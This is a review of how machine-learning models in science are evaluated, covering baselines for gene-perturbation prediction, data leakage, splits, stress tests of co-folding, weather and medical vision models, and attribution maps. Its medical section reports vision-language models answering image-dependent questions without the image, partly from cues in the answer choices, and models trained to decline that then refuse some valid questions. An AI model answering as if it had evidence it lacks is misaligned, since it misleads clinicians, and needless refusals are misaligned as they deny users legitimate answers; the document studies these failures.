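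The mean baseline does surprisingly well, given that it ignores which perturbation it is predicting. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, a Pfizer study, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that its success depends on how predictions are scored. Across all genes, the correlation between predicted and real changes in expression was 0.07 higher for the mean than for GEARS, a deep-learning model, and 0.10 higher than for scGPT. On the 20 genes that changed most, the differences were not significant. The researchers also tested whether the prediction for each perturbation was closer to its real effect than the predictions for other perturbations were. The mean necessarily did no better than chance on this test, because its prediction is always the same.

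Mejia, Miller and colleagues argue in *Diversity by Design* (2025) that the usual scores reward a model for predicting the average. One cause is the bias introduced by measuring changes from untreated cells. Suppose every perturbation raises X by 4 and lowers Y by 4, and switching on gene A also raises Z by 1. The real change for A is (4, −4, 1). The mean baseline predicts (4, −4, 0), which has a correlation of 0.99 with the real change even though it misses the only effect specific to A. If changes are measured from the average perturbed cell instead, the real change is (0, 0, 1) and the baseline predicts (0, 0, 0), which earns no credit.

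The other cause is that most perturbations noticeably change only a small share of genes, so an error averaged equally over thousands of genes depends little on whether a model got those genes right. A model trained to minimise this error can drift towards predicting the average for every perturbation, which researchers call mode collapse.

Their best evidence is a test that needs no model. They took the cells that had received a given perturbation, split them randomly into two halves, and used one half to predict the other. This imitates repeating the experiment, so it should be about as good as a prediction can get. Yet on one of their two datasets, the repeat scored worse on ordinary squared error than both the mean baseline and the average of untreated cells. The half-sized sample was noisier than those large averages, and the noise added more to the error than measuring the right perturbation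 removed. A score that can rank a repeat of the experiment below these averages is a poor way to rank models.

Mejia and colleagues propose a weighted error, Σ w × (real − predicted)², summed over genes, in which w is larger for genes whose response distinguishes a perturbation from the others. On a related weighted score, a perfect prediction gets 1 and the mean baseline can't exceed zero. The repeat experiment ranked first under these measures, as it should. When the researchers trained GEARS to minimise the weighted error, its median score on gene pairs rose from −0.068 to 0.555.

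That is a large improvement, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result for pairs, because the new comparison left out the additive baseline, which had beaten every deep model on pairs. Its baselines were the untreated average, the mean and the repeat experiment. GEARS gained less on unseen genes, where it beat the mean only on the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes. It was also the only deep model the researchers retrained. Five of the six authors work for a biotechnology company, and the sixth helped develop scGPT.

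### The comparisons of 2026

Larger studies have since confirmed that results depend heavily on the choice of score. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. On unseen genes, the correlation between predicted and real expression was above 0.95 for most datasets and differed little between models. Perturbations with almost no effect got the highest scores, because a cell that barely changes is easy to predict. When the researchers scored the predicted changes in expression instead, perturbations with large effects did better.

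Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, gives an extreme example, in which GEARS scored 0.977 on whole expression profiles and 0.076 on changes, against 0.267 for simply predicting the average change. (This is a single-author preprint that names the wrong cell line for one of its datasets, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

Li and colleagues found that PerturbNet, a deep-learning model, was best at identifying the affected genes, both for unseen genes and for pairs, which suggests that deep learning can help with this task. The foundation models did less well and understated the differences between perturbations. scGPT's predictions moved closer to the population average the longer it trained. No method generalized consistently to new cell types.

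*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prediction models and three baselines, and found that the complex models did not consistently beat simple linear ones on broad trends in gene expression. In one test on cells from unfamiliar donors, the predictions of all nine had a correlation above 0.9 with the real changes, but the 50 genes they predicted would change most overlapped by only about 35% with the 50 that did. When predicting drug responses, two models got the direction of change right for about 81% of the affected genes but predicted an overall response less than a third of its real size. A linear baseline came closest to the real size but got the direction right only about 49% of the time. The better model therefore depends on whether a laboratory needs to know the direction or the size of the response.

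Even measures designed to focus on the affected genes can go wrong. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found a fault in a common way of deciding which genes a model predicts will change. The evaluation software runs a statistical test that compares perturbed cells with untreated ones. Many models produce only one predicted profile per perturbation, so the software copies it to match the number of measured cells. The test treats these copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6, although it adds no information.

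As a result, 67.1% of the 620.9 million predictions tested were statistically significant. The figure was 69.2% for a baseline that predicts an ordinary untreated cell, and therefore no effect. The fault also affected the rankings. Precision scores depend on how many genes are counted as predicted to change. The winner on precision at the longest list of genes differed from the winner at 50 genes in 86.7% of comparisons.

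To reduce the problem, Panagopoulos and colleagues based their final ranking on the 50 to 200 genes with the strongest effects. They also left out the perturbed gene, since it is easy to predict that silencing a gene lowers its expression. The table gives part of their results for unseen genes, averaged over six datasets.

| Method | Squared error | Correlation with real changes | Overlap with the most affected genes |
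|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Gene Ontology | 0.127 | 0.548 | 7.2% |
| Random forest, scFoundation | 0.118 | 0.519 | 7.1% |
| Mean baseline | 0.124 | 0.489 | 6.7% |
| Linear model | 0.143 | 0.477 | 6.1% |
| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.452 | 6.3% |
| Untreated average | 0.146 | 0.332 | 4.7% |

A random forest is an older method that averages the answers of many decision trees, and the Gene Ontology catalogues what biologists know about each gene's role. Combined, they did better than the mean on correlation and overlap but slightly worse on squared error. The linear model that did so well in 2025 did worse than the mean here, perhaps because the earlier study scored the genes with the highest expression and this one scored those that changed most.

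By October 2026, the critics of the scoring had turned out to be largely right. Some of the mean baseline's success came from scores that favour averages, and beating it on such a score proves little. But even with better scoring, there is not yet evidence that pretraining on millions of cells gives a reliable advantage on unseen genes. The methods that did beat the mean in these studies relied on curated biological knowledge, on data from other perturbation experiments, or on a simple predictor built on top of a foundation model's descriptions of genes. The October study used default settings and did not include scGPT or newer models such as State and TxPert, which its researchers plan to add, so one of those may yet do better. For a biologist choosing which genes to follow up, the last column of the table is more discouraging than the ranking, because even the best method missed more than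 nine in ten of the most affected genes.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

In physics, the baseline is often a good conventional method, but researchers run it badly or choose a slow version. Engineers simulate air and water by dividing space into a grid and solving the equations of fluid flow at each point. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers build machine-learning models to do the same job faster.

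Suppose a conventional program takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, with an error of 0.1%, and one second on a coarse grid, with an error of 2%. A neural network takes two seconds and also has an error of 2%. At equal accuracy, the network takes twice as long as the conventional program, but its developers could truthfully call it 50 times faster by comparing it with the fine-grid run.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed machine learning for fluid equations and argue that weak baselines and biased reporting have made the field too optimistic. *Evaluation of data driven low-rank matrix factorization for accelerated solutions*, a paper on a related equation, describes how this happens. Researchers tune their own network carefully but barely tune the conventional method, or they focus on the narrow set of problems where the network does better. They may also leave out bad results (outcome reporting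 bias), and papers with disappointing results may never be published (publication bias). The paper cites evidence that both biases are widespread in this area.

Biologists can check a baseline such as the mean in a few lines of code. Checking a claimed speed-up in fluid simulation requires an expert who knows which conventional method is best for that problem and how to run it well.

### How test answers leak into training

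A strong baseline doesn't help if the test is compromised. In a modelling competition, an outside organiser keeps the test data from the contestants, but most scientists collect one dataset, split it into training and test sets themselves, and have access to both throughout the project, so information can easily leak between them. Contamination of language-model benchmarks is a version of the same problem.

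Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage, including the basic mistake of having no separate test set. The table covers the main types that can remain even when the data is split into training and test sets.

| Kind of leak | How it can happen |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | A researcher copies rare cases to balance the data and then splits it, so the same case lands on both sides |
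| Preparing all the data together | A researcher fills in missing values, or picks the most useful measurements, with the test cases included |
| Features that encode the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure |
| Related samples | Images of the same patient appear in both training and test sets |
| Information from the future | A model trains on data from later dates than the cases it has to predict |

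Using all the data to choose measurements can inflate the test score, even if the model never trains on the test cases. Suppose a study has 20 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no genetic markers unrelated to the illness. By chance alone, about 59 of the markers will match the diagnosis in at least 16 of the 20 patients. If a researcher keeps those markers and only then sets aside ten patients as a test, each marker will be right for about 80% of the test patients on average, but for only half of new patients. Setting the ten patients aside before choosing any markers would have shown that the markers were useless.

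In their 2023 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. Among the listed reviews, one in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and two in radiology found them in 39 of 50 and 16 of 62.

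The list covers only fields where somebody looked for leaks, so it can't show what share of all scientific papers have them. The true number is probably much higher than 648, because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code, and many leaks are hidden in the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the two researchers say their count is probably "a vast underestimate". A leak means that a paper's reported score can't support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

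Their own case study is about predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on the subject and found leaks in all four that made this comparison. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had reused that team's completed dataset, which contained the leak. The fourth had included measurements that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. According to Princeton University, a reader could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone.

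The civil war papers included a reasonable baseline and still reached the wrong conclusion, because a baseline does not make a comparison reliable when the data contain leakage. Leakage affected the simple models too, but the complex models' claimed advantage disappeared once the leaks were fixed.

### Choosing what to hold out

Even without duplicates, a random split often tests a model on cases very similar to those it trained on. If a dataset has ten tissue images from each of 100 patients, a random split will put images from nearly every patient on both sides. A model could then score well partly by recognising patients. To find out how it would do on new patients, researchers have to keep all of each patient's images on the same side. Proteins from the same family also resemble each other, so researchers have to hold out whole families to test predictions for new ones. A model meant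 to forecast future events has to be tested only on data from after its training period.

Mao and colleagues measured how much the choice of test data can affect a model's score. They tested models on genes absent from training, chosen either at random or because their proteins were unlike those of the training genes. The number of test genes was the same in both cases. With the dissimilar genes, the overlap between the 50 genes predicted to change most and the 50 that really did was 23% lower on average, and the correlation between predicted and real changes was 7% lower. A similar test with unfamiliar cancer cell lines reduced the overlap by 21%.

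The average squared error, however, was about 10% better on the dissimilar genes. A laboratory that reported only this error would have concluded that the harder test was easier. The dissimilar genes may have had smaller effects, so that cautious predictions produced smaller errors. The researchers found the weakness with the stricter split only because they also checked which genes the models had identified.

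The right split depends on how the model will be used, so a stricter one isn't always better. Kapoor and Narayanan count related samples in the training and test data as leakage unless the scientific claim is about cases related in the same way. Models that predict the effect of perturbing two genes together usually train on the single perturbations of both. Mejia and colleagues call this some data leakage, but it is legitimate if the model's users will also have those measurements. Mao and colleagues found that, for the genes that changed most, models predicted the wrong direction of change about 36% of the time when neither perturbed gene had appeared in training, 29% when one had, and 23% when both had. A laboratory that has already perturbed every gene singly can expect an error rate of about 23%, but one that wants predictions for untested genes should expect closer to 36%.

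## How do stress tests expose failures that benchmarks miss?

Even with a clean split between training and test data, a benchmark tests a model only on the cases somebody collected. If doctors placed a ruler beside every cancer they photographed and left rulers out of the other photographs, a model that detects rulers would score as well as one that detects cancers, however the photographs were split. A stress test can tell the two models apart because the tester deliberately changes the input or the conditions to find where a model fails.

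To build a stress test, the tester starts with a fact the model's output should reflect, for example that a ruler has no bearing on whether a mark is cancer. The tester then knows in advance that adding a ruler to a photograph of a harmless mole should not change the diagnosis. The tester adds the ruler, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. Like a baseline, this works without seeing inside the model. It often doesn't require a confirmed diagnosis either, since the tester only needs to know that the two outputs should match.

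| Change | Skin-cancer example | What a sound model does |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Add a ruler beside a harmless mole | Gives the same output |
| Decisive | Replace the cancer with healthy skin but leave the ruler | Changes its output |
| Beyond the training data | Use phone photographs taken in poor light | Stays accurate, or reports low confidence |

A model that labels every photograph "harmless" would pass any test with an irrelevant change, so testers need decisive changes as well.

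### Drug molecules in ruined pockets

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein and the position, or pose, of a small molecule bound to it. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if the root-mean-square distance between its atoms and their measured positions is within 2 ångströms. (A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.) AlphaFold 3 gets about 81% of poses right on PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, compared with 38% for the previous best method.

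Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models respond correctly when binding becomes physically implausible. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold it in place. The researchers took the 11 amino acids closest to the ATP and replaced all of them in one of three ways:

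- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP
- with phenylalanine, a bulky one, which fills the pocket
- with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity

All four models kept ATP in essentially the same pose when the binding pocket of the protein CDK2 was changed to all glycine. When it was changed to phenylalanine, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted the ATP but were still biased toward the original pocket, while Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom left it entirely inside. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, which the models had not trained on. Three models kept nearly the same pose through all three changes to the pocket, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the pose wrong even with the pocket unchanged.

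They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Whichever change they made, more than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed in place. Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, the pose still matched the original in 42% to 52% of cases after the changes, compared with 78% before them.

Masters and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. Most of these models look up related proteins and use their sequences and structures as extra input. Changing a few amino acids will probably bring up the same related proteins, so most of the model's input stays the same.

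A stress test is only as reliable as the tester's expectation of the correct result. The researchers checked theirs by using physics simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay in the pocket.

| CDK2 pocket | Probability that ATP stays bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| All glycine | 0.42 |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models because ATP still binds fairly often after this change. ATP keeps some contacts with the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks its way in. The models fail much more clearly on the other two changes.

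The simulations also cast doubt on one of the paper's own interpretations. In another test, the researchers added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, which weakens its hold on the protein. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their simulations, the sugar with one methyl group stayed bound with a probability of 0.81, compared with 0.91 for ordinary glucose. The probability fell to 0.06 only after the second was added. So Chai-1 moved the sugar too early, and the three models that barely moved it were probably right at that point. Boltz-1 later made the opposite error, keeping the sugar near the pocket even after all five methyl groups were added. If the researchers had tested only a single drastic change, Chai-1 would have looked like the best of the four models.

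In *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, a review of protein design, Lu and Huang (2026) point out that structure-prediction models often train only on molecules that bind. Their confidence scores therefore rate the predicted pose on the assumption that binding happens, so a chemist would be wrong to read a high score as evidence of binding.

### The same models on new molecules

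A model can fail these tests and still be useful for molecules that do bind. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2025) compared model predictions with 557 unpublished structures from a drug project targeting Mac1, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each got about 70% of the poses right, Boltz-2 got 52%, and a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a fixed protein structure, got 41%. The models did about as well on ligands unlike any in their training data, so memorised ligands can't explain much of their success.

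The protein itself was not new, however. Public databases held structures of up to 326 of the project's other molecules before the models' training data ended, and all 557 new ligands bind in the same pocket. AlphaFold 3 did badly when the protein changed shape, missing all 20 cases in which a loop swung open and 15 of the 19 in which the backbone twisted.

Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a ligand binds, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with measured potency. But their average error was about 1.6 kilocalories per mole, compared with 0.93 for predicting the average potency for every compound. A straight-line correction reduced the error to about 0.7, but the chemists needed measurements to make it. In hit lists for three other proteins, AlphaFold 3's confidence was worse than ordinary docking scores at separating molecules that bind from those that don't, as Lu and Huang's point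 would suggest.

A harder test used G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a large family of proteins that many drugs target. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes from receptor families that were not in its reported training data. The model's top-ranked pose was correct in 37% of cases, even with a looser limit of 2.5 ångströms. Some of the ligands bind at a secondary site, but the model often placed them in the receptor's main pocket. When the researchers repeated the test with the newer Boltz-2, most of the improvement came from the 73 complexes that were now in its training data. On the rest, the two versions did not differ significantly.

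The confidence score was more useful here. When it was above 0.95, the pose was correct more than 75% of the time, and ligands wrongly placed in the main pocket always scored below 0.80. Physics-based docking also repaired many errors, with a correct pose among its top five in 45 of 84 failed cases. But the researchers had first used the known answers to remove 55 cases in which Boltz picked the wrong pocket, and if those count, docking rescued about a third of the failures. (Some of the authors work for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.)

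A co-folding model can give chemists good poses when the ligand is known to bind in a well-studied pocket and the confidence is high, but it is unreliable for predicting whether a molecule binds at all or what a mutation in the pocket will do.

### Medical questions without the picture

Some medical benchmarks pair a short case description with an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, and offer several answers. If the answer depends on the image, a model that isn't shown the image should have to guess or, preferably, decline to answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, removing the images and making several other changes. The table gives the results for GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study.

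| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA, 1,141 questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM, 743 questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, 175 questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, answers reordered | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, all four wrong answers replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-5's score dropped only slightly on JAMA, mostly because the text alone often contains enough to answer the questions. Clinicians had agreed that the image was necessary for the 175 questions, yet GPT-5 got 37.7% right without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which was the most sensible behavior among the models.

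When the researchers replaced the wrong answer choices with answers to unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to exactly the guessing rate. Its extra points must therefore have come from the original wrong choices. Those choices may have hinted at which diagnosis was likely, or they may have matched a published case that GPT-5 had seen in training.

The evidence from reordering the answers is weaker than the paper suggests. Without the image, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right after the reordering, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that it relies on the position of the answers. With the image, it got eight more right, which they attribute largely to chance. Both changes could be due to chance, since there were only 175 questions.

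The last test of this kind replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong answer, making that answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which is still far above guessing, so GPT-5 often based its answer on the new image. The new images may also have been harder to read, according to the paper.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and an older Gemini model kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

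In one test, researchers trained a small language model that can't process images on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA therefore isn't evidence that a model reads X-rays well.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, and Mistral-Small-4 kept 87.1% of its correct answers. Gemma-4-26B responded 1,562 times with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". With no image at all, Mistral-Small-4 kept 86.0% of its correct answers while answering "yes" to only 1.6% of the questions, so nearly all the answers it kept must have been "no". A model that almost always answers "no" looks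 accurate when most of the findings are absent.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran the same control on a wider range of questions, drawn from ten fields, some of them medical. Without the image, at least one of the five models tested was right on 46% of the questions. That figure would rise with every model added, so it overstates what any one of them can do. Access to the image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the field. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a run of GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed. Asked whether a musician could reach out and touch the director, Astra answered that the director was too far away, which happened to be right.

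### Weather beyond the record

Record-breaking weather is a stress test for AI weather models. A physics-based forecast solves equations for the motion of the air, and those equations are the same at 41°C as at 39°C. An AI model learns from a few decades of past weather, so it may do badly in conditions it has never seen. In a 2026 study, a different Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, with larger errors when the margins were larger. They concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented weather.

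Two studies from October 2026 suggest that much of this came from how the forecasts were scored. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 2022 forecasts from three AI models with those from HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather centre ECMWF. They counted a record whenever a place passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that month. These are the results for heat records on land.

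| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The AI models forecast too few records because they are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the record is 40°C and the weather is equally likely to produce 37°C or 42°C. Such a model will forecast the average, 39.5°C, and miss every new record. A single run of a physics model produces one possible outcome, so it will forecast 42°C about half the time, catching about half of the new records and raising some false alarms.

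The earlier study scored only the days that broke a record, so it didn't penalise false alarms, and HRES came out ahead. When every day is scored, the AI models generally do better, especially for forecasts several days ahead. But that score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss. Biegert and colleagues also measured how much information each forecast contained, separately from how often it predicted extremes, and found roughly the same amount across the models. A city that opens cooling centres in a heatwave might well prefer HRES, since a false alarm does it much less harm than a missed record.

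A fairer way to test AI is with an ensemble, a set of many forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one, using a score that counts both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' errors were 18% to 34% lower for heat records and 34% to 41% lower for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat shrank to 2% to 10%. For wind records two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble and the fourth was 29% worse.

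Errors that grow with the size of a heat record don't prove that a model can't extrapolate. Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low if researchers select only the days that turned out hotter than expected, and lower still if they select more extreme days. A stress test needs to compare the model's error with the error a perfect model would have on the same days, which isn't always zero.

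The AI advantage over the physics ensemble has some weak points. For one AI ensemble, about 99% of the improvement on heat records came from raising fewer false alarms on days when no record fell. There were only 28 cases of the most extreme heat. The ranking also depends on which estimate of past weather is used to score the forecasts. With ECMWF's own analysis instead of the usual historical dataset, three of the four AI ensembles generally did worse than the physics ensemble on heat records, although they mostly did better on the more extreme ones. Weather stations provide a more independent check. According to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), AI models fine-tuned on ECMWF's analysis strongly outperformed the physics ensemble when compared with station measurements, including on record-breaking heat.

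A local record may also be an easier test than it seems. A record for March in Norway could be an ordinary day in Spain, and the training data for a global model includes many such days. This is why Van Velthoven and colleagues limit their claim to local records.

Studies cited by Biegert and colleagues find that AI models predict the paths of tropical cyclones at least as well as physics models, but persistently underestimate their intensity and peak winds. Cyclones stronger than any in the training data are a harder case, and few occur naturally, but researchers can simulate more. *Gray Swan Factory* (2026) shows that small changes to the starting conditions can turn ordinary hurricanes into storms with a central pressure below the 940 hectopascals of Hurricane Sandy. Researchers could run AI and physics models from the same altered conditions and see where their forecasts differ. With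 no observed outcome to check against, they would have to trust the physics model as the reference.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton later explained them with his law of gravity, which says that the force weakens with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, tests whether a model that learns to predict paths also learns the law behind them. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on planetary orbits, and it predicted them very accurately.

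They then used a test they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the model a little further, on a small set of examples from a new task: predicting the force on the planet at each point of its path. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, so the rule the model learns reveals its underlying assumptions. If the model had organised its knowledge of orbits around gravity, its predictions should have followed Newton's law. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched those predictions, they got a nonsensical one.

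The meaning of this failure is debatable. Force determines how a planet's velocity changes, so anyone could in principle calculate the force from the model's predicted positions. In that sense the information is there, but the model doesn't have it in a form that carries over to a related task. This matters a great deal to someone who hopes to learn new physics from the model or use it on a system with two suns, but not to someone who only wants the next position of a planet in a similar system. Training the model differently might also have led it to learn the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, says the reason for the failure was still unclear and tries to find it.

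### When an unnatural test matters

The main objection to stress tests is that many use inputs too unrealistic to matter. For example, nobody is developing a drug for a protein with 11 phenylalanines packed into its pocket, and radiologists won't submit photographs of cats.

The failure rate on an unnatural test shouldn't be taken as the failure rate in ordinary use. AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of its correct poses after Masters and colleagues disrupted the binding pocket, but that doesn't mean half of its predictions in a real project will be wrong. On Mac1, about 70% were right. An unnatural test can still reveal what a model relies on, and researchers can then look for ordinary cases where relying on it would cause errors. The results with altered pockets suggested that co-folding models favour the usual binding site whatever the chemistry. The GPCR study found what looks like the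 same bias in real complexes, where the model placed ligands from secondary sites in the main pocket.

Whether an input is unnatural also depends on the user. Protein designers deliberately make proteins that don't exist in nature, and Lu and Huang describe inputs outside the training data as typical of protein designers' work. Tumours and viruses can become resistant to a drug through a mutation in the pocket where it binds. A team that wants to predict resistance needs a model that responds to such mutations, so the altered pockets are close to its real task. But resistance may need only one or two mutations, so a better test for that team would use known resistance mutations with measured effects on binding.

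The medical tests also differ in how closely they match real use. In a hospital, an upload can fail or a clerk can attach the wrong patient's scan, so tests with missing or mismatched images are directly relevant. Reordering the answer choices can show that a benchmark score is unreliable, but it has little to do with how a model will behave in a clinic, where cases don't come with five possible answers.

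The response to a failure should depend on how often the conditions that trigger it arise. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Before the training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45% to 88% of such cases, and afterwards in 3% to 18%. But the trained models also refused some questions with a perfectly good image. Across repeated training runs of one model, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. If a hospital loses or mixes up one image in 1,000, even the lowest of those rates would mean about 35 needless refusals for each bad image. A simple check that a file has arrived would easily catch the blank images, so mismatched scans are the better reason for the training.

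A team choosing its own tests can start by listing how its real inputs will vary, then prioritize changes that are common or would do serious harm. It should confirm the expected result independently, as the simulations did for the glycine pocket, and increase each change in steps to find where the model starts to go wrong. It should also decide before testing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because in the weather studies that choice alone changed which model ranked first.

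## Can explanation methods show that a scientific model is right for the wrong reason?

Someone has to suspect a weakness before they can design a stress test for it. For example, a researcher might paste a ruler into a photograph of a mole after suspecting that rulers affect the model's output. Many researchers hope that explanation methods can suggest which weaknesses to test for. These methods produce an account of what drove a trained model's output, usually a map of the most influential parts of the input. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation because a separate method produces it after training. Such explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice about beer reviews, but a scientist checking a model before using it has more time and can compare many cases.

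### How an attribution map works

An attribution method gives each input a score for its influence on the output. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, so the scores form a map, also known as a saliency map or heat map. The simplest kind is the gradient map, which uses the derivative of the output f with respect to each input:

gradient scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the output would change if input i changed very slightly and everything else stayed the same.

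Very slight changes can mislead. Suppose a skin-cancer model has only two inputs, each between 0 and 1. One is how irregular the mark is (m), and the other is how clearly a ruler is visible (r). The model's cancer score is

f(m, r) = 0.2m + 2r − r²

A photograph with a very irregular mark and a clear ruler has m = 1 and r = 1, so it scores 1.2, and the ruler contributes 1 of that. The ruler's effect has levelled off at this point, because the score's derivative with respect to r is 2 − 2r, which is zero when r = 1. The gradient map therefore gives the mark 0.2 and the ruler zero.

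Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of any features, such as a black image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of m = 0 and r = 0, the two scores are:

- Mark: 1 × ∫₀¹ 0.2 dα = 0.2
- Ruler: 1 × ∫₀¹ (2 − 2α) dα = 1

With this method, the scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline, which here is 1.2. Each score therefore depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were a photograph with a ruler in it, xᵢ − bᵢ would be zero for the ruler, and so would its score. The method explains why the model's output is higher for one image than for another, and a ruler that appears in both can't be the reason.

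Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It divides each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a share of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. When the shares reach the pixels, they form a map of each pixel's share of the output.

### Sorting thousands of maps

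Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare two image classifiers that both recognised horses very accurately. The LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the first, a deep neural network, but the lower left corner for the second, an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming the picture's source. The tags had long gone unnoticed in the dataset, a standard one with 9,963 images.

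Cutting out the tag made the older model much less likely to label the image "horse" but barely changed the neural network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's label from "car" to "horse". Researchers call reliance on such a cue the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them:

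1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, such as all the horse photographs.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, a method that links each map to the ones most like it and looks for tightly linked groups.
4. Check how distinct the groups are. The clustering produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two of them indicates well-separated groups.
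5. Have a person inspect the few groups that result, especially the odd ones.

The researchers went beyond the published method by removing or changing the suspected cue and measuring the output again, which showed whether the model depended on it.

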